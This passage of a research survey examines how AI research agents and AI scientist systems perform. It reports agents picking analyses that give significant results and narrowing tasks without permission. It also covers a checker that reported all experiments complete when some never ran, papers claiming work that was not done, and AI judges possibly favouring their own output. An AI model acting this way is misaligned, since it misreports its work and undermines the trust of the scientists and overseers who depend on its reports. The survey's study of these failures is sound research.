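Gao and Xiao then tested whether AI peer review would settle such disagreements. Two AI reviewers rated each report and criticised its methods, and the agents revised their work. The revisions did little to bring the estimates closer together. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of the middle half of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the middle and 36% moved away from it.

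In the last stage, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised again, and the spread fell by 80–99% among agents that had settled on the same kind of measure. Much of the drop came from imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, and Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for either change. An auditor who saw only the final reports on market efficiency might mistake the agreement for confirmation.

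Agreement can also come from using a single model. All the agents that ran on Claude Opus measured market efficiency with the variance ratio, while 87% of those on Claude Sonnet used correlations between successive price changes. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 agents that ran on OpenAI models, 34 measured trading volume by counting shares. Someone who had used only those agents would have found almost unanimous agreement that trading volume fell.

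Human analysts also disagree. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in April 2026, at least five people independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a set tolerance. In one respect the agents varied less than people. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, while 58% of the human teams calculated relative changes from one period to the next, which no agent did. Gao and Xiao think the wording of the instructions may partly explain this difference.

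### Who decides which analyses are reasonable

Multiverse analysis means running every reasonable specification and examining the spread of results. That spread depends on which specifications count as reasonable. If someone includes enough bad ones, almost any finding will look fragile. *IPMAN* (2026) cites an analysis of political science with 3.6 billion specifications, as well as critics who describe such exercises as "flooding the zone" or "manufacturing of doubt". Someone can also make a finding look solid by excluding the specifications that contradict it.

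One safeguard is to choose the alternative specifications before anyone sees the results. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 papers, an agent fixes them and the method of calculating uncertainty before any agent estimates an alternative. The agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to test the relationship between treatment and outcome. This prevents agents from choosing specifications based on the results, but a mistaken idea of which specifications are reasonable would still affect every paper.

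Gao and Xiao used similar precautions when they reanalysed ten published papers. One agent listed possible choices, and another graded them by whether they addressed the quantity in the paper's claim, suited the study's design and differed from choices already on the list. Of 1,857 choices, the second agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. For three of the papers, it rated the paper's own main choice invalid.

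A model from another company then repeated the exercise. The two models gave the same grade to 221 of the 334 options that appeared on both lists (66%). Their grades were less reliable for the choices closer to conceptual review. They agreed on only 60% of the choices about what to measure and in whom, compared with 74% of those about statistical technique.

Disagreements between the two models could change whether a paper's conclusion was supported. For one randomized study, the first model chose a significance test under which none of 180 specifications supported the published conclusion. The second model chose another test, and 38% of its specifications supported it. For another paper, the second model never proposed adjusting for a trend that the first had treated as essential, and support was 46%, compared with 10% for the first model. Gao and Xiao point out that a specification no agent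 proposes cannot affect the result.

It isn't obvious that a result should carry more weight because more specifications produce it. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) requires all the specifications in a set to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones, and does not assume that their frequencies can be read as probabilities. Measuring volume in both dollars and shares fails the first condition if the question is how much volume changed, and the average of +6.1% and −4.6% would not describe the change in either measure.

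One of the ten papers shows why the most common answer may be wrong even when the specifications are comparable. Of its 192 specifications, 91 (47%) supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an apparent effect before the treatment began. Something other than the treatment was probably responsible, and repeating the analysis with other settings didn't remove its influence.

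### What traces add

Artifacts were valuable in these experiments. Five of the ten published papers gave a specific assurance about the analysis that their own data contradicted. One paper stated that a stricter way of calculating uncertainty made no difference to its results. When the agents tried it, every main result lost statistical significance, which no reader could have discovered from the manuscript.

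Traces can reveal even more, because a final script contains only the chosen specification. The welfare researchers required their agents to write a clean script that reproduced only the main finding. A person who ran it would get the reported number but wouldn't learn about the 99 alternatives. With the trace, an auditor could see all 100 estimates, notice that the agent had reported one from the edge of the range, and read its reasons.

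The written record can make an agent look more restrained than it is. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" from simulated data with no real effects. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of runs and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, about the rates expected from reporting the best of 15 and 41 independent tests. Some agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

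To measure the selection, Gunsilius and colleagues replay the agent instead of relying on its account. They draw random subsamples of the data and run the chosen analysis on each. They then start the agent afresh on some subsamples where that analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one, and on others where it doesn't, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. The ratio

λ = P(agent chooses this analysis, given a p-value at least this low) / P(agent chooses this analysis)

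is 1 if the results have no influence on the choice. The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by λ. For example, if an agent chooses an analysis 30% of the time overall but 60% of the time when the result is favourable, λ is 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06.

On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. An auditor who read the trace would have seen this attempt but couldn't have calculated that ratio from a single run. Replaying takes many runs and works only if the agent returns to the same analysis often enough to count, which is less likely when the request is very open-ended.

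The correction also can't show whether the chosen analysis fits the question. If an agent analyzes the flow of migrants when the question is about the stock, the corrected p-value is accurate but applies to the wrong quantity. Gao and Xiao acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which can't establish whether a paper's original measures capture what they are supposed to.

More precise instructions would prevent some of this disagreement. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the details that the team had left out made little difference. This result covers only one specification and doesn't show that the team chose the right one.

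The market agents' instructions named the quantity only as "Trading Volume", which could mean dollars or shares. With complete traces from all 150 agents, an auditor might identify those that had chosen one or the other because of the result. The others would have chosen honestly between two good measures, and someone would still have to decide which one answers the question. A broker who charges a fee per share needs the number of shares, while someone who wants to know how much money changes hands needs the dollar amount.

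## Studies of the questions and hypotheses that AI systems choose

People chose the questions about muons, immigration and trading volume, and most benchmarks also give agents the question. An AI scientist system that picks its own question can make a conceptual error before it writes any code. The question may be trivial, an earlier paper may have answered it, or its framing may assume the answer.

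In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts on language technology scored proposals by people and by an AI system, and noticed errors like these. One AI proposal aimed to help models write code that, according to one reviewer, the models had already memorized. Another relied on a model to flag its own hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). If models could do this reliably, hallucination would be a much smaller problem. A programmer could implement either proposal exactly as written. Humility tuning has a similar flaw, since its metric works only if a model that answers "I don't know" actually lacks the answer.

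### Ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the 2024 study, to see whether the ideas' early scores held up. Each researcher received a random idea from a topic they had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. All of them proposed new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or solving maths problems.

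The researchers didn't know who or what had produced their idea. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. On average, they spent 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know the source either, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
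|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each of the four scores. The human ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and barely changed on the other three. The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant on all four scores.

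Human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, not that the human ideas were better. The human ideas also weren't the participants' best work, since most people in the 2024 study thought of an idea on the spot and, on average, placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

Careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the result. Reviewers rated the code for both groups at an average of 3.58 out of 5 for quality, and judged the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. An auditor who assessed only code quality would have had no reason to prefer either group.

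The main change was that reviewers of the finished projects could see how well the methods had performed. Before the experiments, reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and some made their praise conditional on good results. In those early reviews, the overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers of the finished projects also raised weaknesses that earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked, such as missing comparison methods and high computing costs.

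A sensible research question can lead to a method that doesn't work, and that failure isn't a conceptual error. The scores reflect both failed methods and flawed designs, so the size of the fall doesn't show how common conceptual errors were. Changes to the plans also contributed slightly to the fall. Six AI proposals called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Si and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they left those six out.

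Most of the correlations between the scores for proposals and the scores for finished projects were weak. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals that most excited reviewers tended to be less exciting as finished projects. This is a good reason to show reviewers the experiments as well as the idea. It is also a problem for an AI scientist system that chooses its hypothesis by rating a list of ideas, because it too has to predict how well an idea will turn out before running any experiments.

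### Ideas that somebody had already published

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-generated research documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals from a slightly reduced version of the system in the 2024 study. The rest were published examples: four proposals from that study and ten papers by the first version of Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist. Unlike the reviewers in the 2024 study, these experts were told to presume plagiarism and search for the source.

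The experts looked for methods that matched one or two earlier papers step by step, or that took a significant part from two or three. The earlier papers' authors confirmed such overlap for 12 documents (24%). The total is 18 (36%) when it includes cases for which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't get confirmation. None of these documents credited the earlier work.

One of the confirmed cases was the proposal "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which received an average overall score of 6 out of 10 in the 2024 study. Its method corresponds part by part to the method in a 2023 paper on estimating how confident a language model is in its answers. For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" corresponds to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix".

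Telling experts to presume plagiarism could make them too ready to find it. In four cases the earlier authors lowered the expert's score by two points or more, and the 24% figure takes those changes into account. The figure may be too low, because the experts had limited time to search. Nobody searched a matching set of human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether AI systems reuse ideas more often than people do.

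The system that generated the proposals had its own plagiarism check, which compared each proposal with the ten most similar papers it found in an academic database and discarded only about 1% of the proposals. To see why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o received a copy together with its source, each recognised the match about 89% of the time. When they had to search for the source, the rates fell to 51% and 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies it was given. All the test documents were copies, so these figures don't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag an original proposal.

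Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, found that the first version of The AI Scientist judged novelty poorly. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They gave it two example ideas, and it generated ten more. It labelled all twelve as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known technique that splits training data into small pieces.

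The system used a keyword search to judge whether an idea was novel. It wrote queries for an academic database, read up to ten results for each, and could repeat this up to ten times. If it found no clear match, it marked the idea as novel. One of the supplied ideas, e-fold cross-validation, was already in the database under that name, yet the system called it novel and wrote a paper that cited none of the earlier work. The check had rejected a few ideas in previous tests. The system also scored its ideas for interestingness and feasibility, but these scores had no effect on what it did next.

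Neither fault would show in the code. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) separates novelty from correctness and reproducibility, and defines a novel result as one that changes what the literature contains. A script for "Semantic Resonance" could build the graph exactly as the proposal describes, and every reported number could match the output. An audit compares a paper with its own files, so it would miss the proposal's similarity to somebody else's paper that neither the proposal nor the code mentions.

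A trace could help in some cases. It might list the earlier paper among the search results, or show that the system labeled an idea novel after a few vague queries. But a model can also reproduce a method it learned in training, and then there may be no record of where the idea came from.

Both studies tested models from 2024, so their figures shouldn't be applied to current systems. But the general problem seems to have persisted. Kong and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to June 2026, conclude that even the strongest models still can't judge novelty reliably.

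*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in published papers. Earlier studies suggested that AI ideas span a narrow range. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the system generated for each topic were not near-duplicates. Gupta and Pruthi also found that the titles of AI proposals were more alike than those of human papers on the same topics. An audit of a single study can't detect this narrowness, because each idea may look reasonable on its own.

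### The code audits at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as first author. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Three language models reviewed each of the 253 complete submissions. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6 then went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48.

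*Paper Submissions*, on the Agents4Science conference website, lists the reviewers' scores for each paper beside the result of a code audit by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284, a detailed example, covers whether the files are complete, whether the results look authentic, whether the code matches the paper, how well the code is written, and what someone would need to run it. It also lists questions for the authors, but it has no heading on whether the research question is new or worth answering.

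Some audits found the faults that such a check should find. Agents4Science rated submission 295, on the discovery of new catalysts, "critical" because the code filled in random numbers where the paper needed the results of physical simulations. Agents4Science also looked beyond the code in its report on submission 157, noting that the program did what its authors said but that the research design, a study of a single case, had limits.

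Submission 284 was *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI reviewers will accept fabricated papers. The auditor found "strong alignment" between the code and the paper, including the 25 starting ideas and the method of averaging scores. It still rated the submission high risk because the package contained no results, only a link to another website, and lacked the scripts that calculated the paper's statistics. The auditor also objected that the code called for GPT-5 and said no such model existed, although GPT-5 was one of the conference's three AI reviewers.

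The conference gave the same paper a Best Paper Award, and Jiang and colleagues later published it in the main proceedings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. The award is compatible with the rating because reviewers were judging the work itself, while the rating mostly reflects what an outsider could confirm from the package.

The verdicts differed in the other direction for a paper by the AI system in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. The paper was about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing something it should refuse. The system first hypothesized that jailbreaks make a model's replies inconsistent, so measuring how much repeated replies vary in meaning could detect them. This didn't work, so the system investigated why. It found that well-aligned models give nearly the same refusal every time, and the method counts low variation as a sign that the prompt is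 safe. The paper passed its code audit but was only a borderline accept. The human reviewer valued it for identifying "a clear and reproducible failure mode".

That paper is a good example of an AI system discovering that a measure doesn't capture what it was supposed to, though people helped select the idea and toned down some of the claims. The same project produced weaker questions. Some hypotheses were too simple to support any conclusion, and in one case the system took a paper's remarks about future work as support for an approach that the paper's authors never intended.

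### What reviewers said about importance

Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed submissions, said in Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* that the papers she saw were technically correct "but they were neither interesting nor important." She doubted that current agents could design robust scientific questions, and warned that their technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment." Bianchi and colleagues report that human reviewers found some technically correct work uncreative. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, a study of vaccine research found that chatbots summarised the literature accurately but didn't come up with insightful hypotheses.

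One of the conference's three top papers simulated a job market with AI agents. An economics professor who reviewed it called it "a really interesting paper in a fast-developing area." Silvia Terragni, who worked on the paper, told Science News that the idea came from ChatGPT. She had described her company's problems to it and asked for paper ideas, so her prompt helped steer the model toward a relevant question.

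People generally had more influence on the hypotheses and experimental designs than on the analysis and writing. Submissions with at least 95% reported AI involvement at every stage made up 23.3% of the total but 14.9% of the accepted papers. Human guidance may have improved the questions, but more careful teams may also have been more involved throughout. The figures also depend on authors' reports about their own work. *I Had Three Papers Rejected By A Conference* (2025) reports that three submissions received different autonomy scores, although their human author recalls describing the AI's role in the same way for each.

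The conference's selection process could also have affected what the experts saw, because they read only papers that the AI reviewers had scored highly. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites evidence that AI-written reviews overemphasise technical validity and give less weight to novelty than experts do. If that happened here, more interesting papers with weaker experiments may never have reached a person. The three rejected papers partly fit this description, since the AI reviewers praised their hypotheses as creative but criticised the lack of evidence.

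### How much is a matter of taste

Whether a question is important depends partly on taste, and human experts often disagree about it. The 2024 study measured this by randomly splitting its reviewers into two halves and checking whether one half agreed with the other's choice of the top and bottom quarter of the ideas. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for submissions about language models to ICLR 2024, also a machine-learning conference. *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, the website of an AI reviewing service, reports a rank correlation of only 0.41 between two human reviewers of ICLR 2025 papers.

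AI reviewers also disagree. At Agents4Science, the same set of papers received an average score of 2.3 from GPT-5 and 4.2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's review of one of the three rejected papers called it "an outstanding conceptual paper", while ChatGPT's review criticized the work for being almost entirely conceptual.

These figures are a reason to be cautious about any single expert's opinion, including Wechsler's, that a question is unimportant, but they don't show that importance is only a matter of taste. Reviewers agreed more about papers with results than about ideas alone, so some of the disagreement probably comes from uncertainty about whether an idea will work. However, the conferences also had different papers and reviewers, which may also explain the difference in agreement.

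Taste matters much less for the other two errors. If a 2023 paper already contains the method, or a proposal to fix a model's weakness depends on the model not having that weakness, a reviewer can point to the passage that shows the error, and even someone who finds the topic fascinating would have to accept the objection.

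## Scientists' assessments of complete AI-run studies

An AI system can also make mistakes when it is given a good question. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called Into the Unknown. Scientists chose the research questions and set the standard for an acceptable answer, and AI agents did the rest, from designing the experiments to writing the paper.

### Follow-ups to the scientists' own papers

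Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and they thought good versions would deserve publication. All the experiments could run on a computer.

Some follow-ups had a clear target, such as reconstructing a function from fewer measurements. About half were more exploratory, and the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question. For example, people see a large colour difference as smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up, and the aim of one follow-up was to find out whether this effect arises separately in the eye's different cone channels.

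Claude Opus 5 expanded each proposal into a detailed task description and drafted the grading criteria. The scientists then made 112 edits, some of which corrected the science. For example, one draft included the claim that a certain neural network has a built-in warning signal that grows with its prediction error. The scientist added that the original paper had shown this only for networks trained to keep the signal small. An agent relying on the uncorrected draft would have started from a false premise.

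Each agent received the task description and the original paper with its code and data. It could search the internet and had no time limit. When it stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times to look for unfinished work. It then submitted a paper with its code and logs, and the submission had to meet three conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Papers that met every item | Papers that met at least 90% of items |
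|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The agent did the work it describes, and its numbers match the logs | 21 of 135 | 31 of 135 |
| Completeness | The submission contains the files and records the scientist asked for | 1 of 135 | 15 of 135 |
| Sufficiency | The work meets the scientist's conditions for a successful follow-up | 0 of 135 | 12 of 135 |

One rubric, or list of grading questions, covers integrity, and the other, which is specific to each research direction, covers completeness and sufficiency. In a study of the forces between metal atoms, for example, the new model had to be at least as accurate for tantalum as an earlier model, and the agent had to test it on a second metal. The agents knew all the conditions in advance.

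The judge, the language model GPT-6-Astra, graded every submission four times. An item passed if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

### Why the papers failed

Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and 21 of the papers passed the integrity check. GPT-6-Astra, which was also the judge, wrote 11 of those. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote six, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four, and none of the other six agents' papers passed. GPT-6-Astra also had the highest pass rates on individual items, at 97.8% for integrity items and 83.6% for items specific to the research direction.

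Those scores are much better than "none of 135" suggests, because a paper fails if it misses a single item. The integrity rubric has about 18 items per paper. If an agent had an independent 97.8% chance of passing each item, about two thirds of its papers would pass them all, close to GPT-6-Astra's actual rate of 11 in 15. With an 83.6% chance per item, only about 3% of papers would pass a 20-item list.

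Many of the failures had little to do with scientific judgement. Required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 submissions. These included training logs for every random seed and timestamped plans, which show that the agent didn't change its aims after seeing the results. In 120 submissions the agent didn't follow the required method or protocol, and 83 submissions missed a scientific target. Missing a target isn't necessarily an error, since a new method may be no better than the old one.

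The judge also found inadequate analysis or explanation in 104 submissions. This category is the closest to conceptual error, but it includes analyses that were too thin as well as ones that were wrong, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of conceptual errors. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well agents choose questions, because the scientists supplied the questions.

Most of the integrity failures were discrepancies that an artifact audit is good at finding. The paper and code disagreed in 90 submissions, numbers contradicted the records in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read the judge's reasons and found that typical cases were small, such as a paper that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, or ten random seeds when the agent ran nine. They also checked 256 numbers by hand and found that 53 lacked support. Of those,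 47 appeared elsewhere in the agent's files as the result of something else, and the other six appeared nowhere.

The 21 papers that passed the integrity check are more informative about what an audit would miss. All of them failed at least one of the scientist's conditions for success, and 20 were also incomplete. The released judgements don't directly show how many had conceptual problems, because each overall verdict gives only the first condition that the paper failed. That condition was integrity in 450 of the 540 verdicts, completeness in 86 and meeting the scientist's standard in four. Those four verdicts are probably all for the one complete paper, which was graded four times.

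Of the 15 papers GPT-6-Astra wrote, 11 passed the integrity check and eight had inadequate analysis or explanation, so at least four were in both groups. The same reasoning gives at least one such paper for GPT-5.6-Sol. At least five of the 21 papers therefore reported their work accurately but analysed or explained it inadequately.

### Agents that checked their own work

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see why the agents fell short. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, it recognised a shortfall and reported it instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission.

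Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The model then wrote a program that used the launch script's list to check whether every experiment had finished, so the program reported 41 of 41 complete even though four planned experiments had never started. An auditor could find this error by comparing the plan with the results.

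A run by Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to judge. It was asked to find where a theory of energy transfer between crossing laser beams stops matching detailed simulations. The agent used smaller simulations than the original study and said in advance that they should reproduce the published results to within 30%. The simulations missed the published results by more than that at two of the four test points, and by 81% at the worst one.

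The agent argued that its test had been wrong because the transfer depends on the distance over which the beams interact, so a smaller simulation should give a different answer. It instead compared the small simulations with the theory's predictions for the same small size, and even then only three of the four points passed. The paper reported both the original failure and this explanation, so comparing it with the logs wouldn't show whether the agent had found a real flaw in its test or an excuse for ignoring the result. Somebody who understands the physics would have to decide that. Lee and colleagues counted the run as lenient because the agent never met the original requirement.

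In another run with the same model, several algorithms gave almost identical numbers, and the model used this to support a claim that the algorithms were mathematically equivalent. The match was good evidence that the code worked, but establishing equivalence required a derivation.

The agents don't seem to have lacked time. GPT-6-Astra typically finished in 1.3 hours, although it could have continued. Papers that passed the integrity check came from shorter runs on average, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no relationship between run length and passing after adjusting for the agent and the task.

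*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar behaviour in a test from July 2026. Agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers without seeing the papers, and their authors judged the results. The agents gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and answered criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings. Caveats can make a paper more accurate, but they don't make its experiment any better at answering the question. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the engineering was competent, but that the agents made little scientific progress and the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

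### Where the judge and the scientists disagreed

The scientists set the criteria for Into the Unknown, but they didn't grade all 135 papers. To check the AI judge, Lee and colleagues gave the original papers' authors three anonymous follow-ups each and split their comments into separate criticisms. For each criticism, they looked for a rubric item that addressed it and checked whether the judge had reached the same conclusion.

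| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Addressed by a rubric item | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the aim of the follow-up | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses that a reviewer would raise | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact compared with the original paper | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge and the rubrics together caught 78% of the weaknesses but only 48% of the criticisms about quality and impact. In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this, and the judge passed both with high confidence on the grounds that the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist didn't dispute the comparison, but wanted to know why the new method took the form it did.

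This comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it measures how often the judge missed a flaw but not how often it reported one that wasn't there. A judge that marked every item as failed would have agreed with every criticism that an item covered.

GPT-6-Astra might also have favoured its own papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions for integrity, and it passed 12, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best scores, so favouritism probably doesn't explain that lead, but the number of papers that pass clearly depends on the judge. The finding that no paper met all three conditions is also somewhat uncertain. Lee and colleagues had Opus 5.5 grade 52 submissions four times each, and its results for one paper differed on whether the paper met all three, so at least one grading must have passed it.

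### Kosmos and the experts who couldn't see its code

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad objective from scientists and works for up to 12 hours, alternating between data analysis and literature searches. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in its reports links to a publication or to the code that produced it.

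In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists whether each was supported or refuted. The scientists didn't see the code or publications behind the statements, so they had to redo the analysis in their own way or search the literature. If a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked again.

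| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretive statements, the true share for that type could plausibly range from about 36% to 77%. The system's developers also picked the three reports, which they describe as representative. But the low score fits what the evaluators told them about Kosmos's tendency to overstate its claims. Mitchener and colleagues think it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They add that their test doesn't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to lead to new or interesting findings.

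A statement can be traced to its code and still be false, as in the honesty study. Some of the discoveries in the Kosmos paper are further examples.

One dataset came from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, which protects the brain from injury. Kosmos found that the levels of certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had risen. Because these levels didn't correlate with those of the raw materials for new production, it concluded that cells were recycling old material rather than making nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data contain amounts, not rates, so they can't rule out new production. A substance can stay at the same level when cells are neither making nor using it, or when they use it as fast as they make it.

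Another example concerns genetic variants that protect against type 2 diabetes. Kosmos invented a score for ranking them by the evidence for how they work:

score = P × (1 + C + E)

P is the probability that the variant itself, rather than a neighbouring one, lowers the risk. C is the number of kinds of data that point in the same direction. E adds at most two points for evidence that the variant affects where proteins attach to DNA, including one point for support from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method that finds these sites.

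Variants in the top fifth of the ranking had ChIP-seq support 3.3 times as often as those in the bottom fifth. Mitchener and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the ranking agrees with experimental evidence, but the check is at least partly circular. The score includes a point for ChIP-seq support, so variants with that support would tend to rank higher even if the rest of the formula were useless. A reader could notice this by comparing the formula with the result.

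Kosmos also compared the nerve cells of several species. After it rescaled the measurements, the species' curves lay almost on top of each other, but Kosmos concluded that they differed because a strict statistical test had found differences. Mitchener and colleagues call this conclusion an error. With many cells, such a test can detect differences too small to matter, so it can correctly show that two curves aren't identical when the question is whether they are similar.

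### Three hypotheses against random genes

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) reports independent tests of three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed in radiation biology. Nusrat and Nusrat reconstructed each analysis, then repeated it thousands of times with randomly chosen genes. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so a gene can be associated with an outcome without being specifically connected to it. If random genes predict the outcome as well as the genes Kosmos chose, there is no reason to prefer an explanation based on Kosmos's genes.

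The second hypothesis named two genes, so it has two rows here.

| Claim | Result | Random genes or sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells activate the protective p53 system after radiation | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a group of other genes | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
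| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | Correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.7% |
| The same twelve genes, judged by the size of the effect | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37.4% |

The data on the p53 hypothesis were indistinguishable from noise. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but four cell lines are too few to justify that. Four lines in random order would match the predicted order perfectly, or reverse it perfectly, one time in twelve. So even if the hypothesis were true, the best possible result would probably have missed the usual 5% threshold.

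The CDO1 claim held up, with some reservations. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 did as well as CDO1 or better. That is impressive if Kosmos selected CDO1 in advance for a reason, but much less so if it searched thousands of genes and reported one of the best. The comparison doesn't correct for such a search. Nusrat and Nusrat also acknowledge that they used the same data as Kosmos, so the correlation still needs to be tested in new cell lines.

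The prostate result was ambiguous. Few random gene sets matched the twelve genes' concordance, which is the chance that they correctly predict which of two patients will relapse first. The hazard ratio measures how much the risk of relapse rises with the genes' average activity. A standard test of it gave a p-value of 0.007, which an auditor could reproduce, but more than a third of random sets had an effect at least as large. That test assesses whether the twelve genes are related to relapse at all. Judging whether they are more strongly related to it than other genes requires the comparison with random sets, which wasn't part of the original calculation.

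### A laboratory agent and a sealed answer

*Into the Unknown* and the Kosmos studies rely on simulations or existing data. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) evaluated an agent that collects its own data by running electrical measurements on very cold devices. HERA uses a library that members of the laboratory wrote. It contains measurement procedures, software, scientific papers and rules about what counts as evidence.

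HERA's main task was to work out how the carbon sheets in two pieces of multilayer graphene were stacked. An expert had already measured both pieces and sealed the answers. HERA's conclusions and level of confidence matched the expert's in both cases.

The researchers then removed everything from the library except the software tools and had two models measure the four-layer device again. Claude Opus 5 got the stacking wrong because it started from a false premise about how the correct arrangement conducts electricity. Claude Fable 5 got it right, but the expert rejected two of the four pieces of evidence behind its answer. Someone checking only the final answer would have missed the rejected evidence, as well as the wrong explanations in the particle simulations.

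A language model extracted 151 claims from the agents' records, and the expert graded the reasoning in them without knowing which session each claim came from. The agents chose sensible measurements with or without the full library, but without it they took too little data and misread more of the data they had. A second expert gave the same mark on only 65% of the items both graded and was generally more lenient, but the sessions with the full library still scored higher. The first expert had helped write the library and may have preferred reasoning that followed it.

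Even with the full library, every agent that measured the four-layer device initially misread two peaks in its resistance. The agents attributed the peaks to regions with different electron densities, but they came from the way the sheets were stacked. The library didn't mention the peaks, though its rules kept the agents from using them to determine how the sheets were stacked. One session's final report still included the mistaken explanation.

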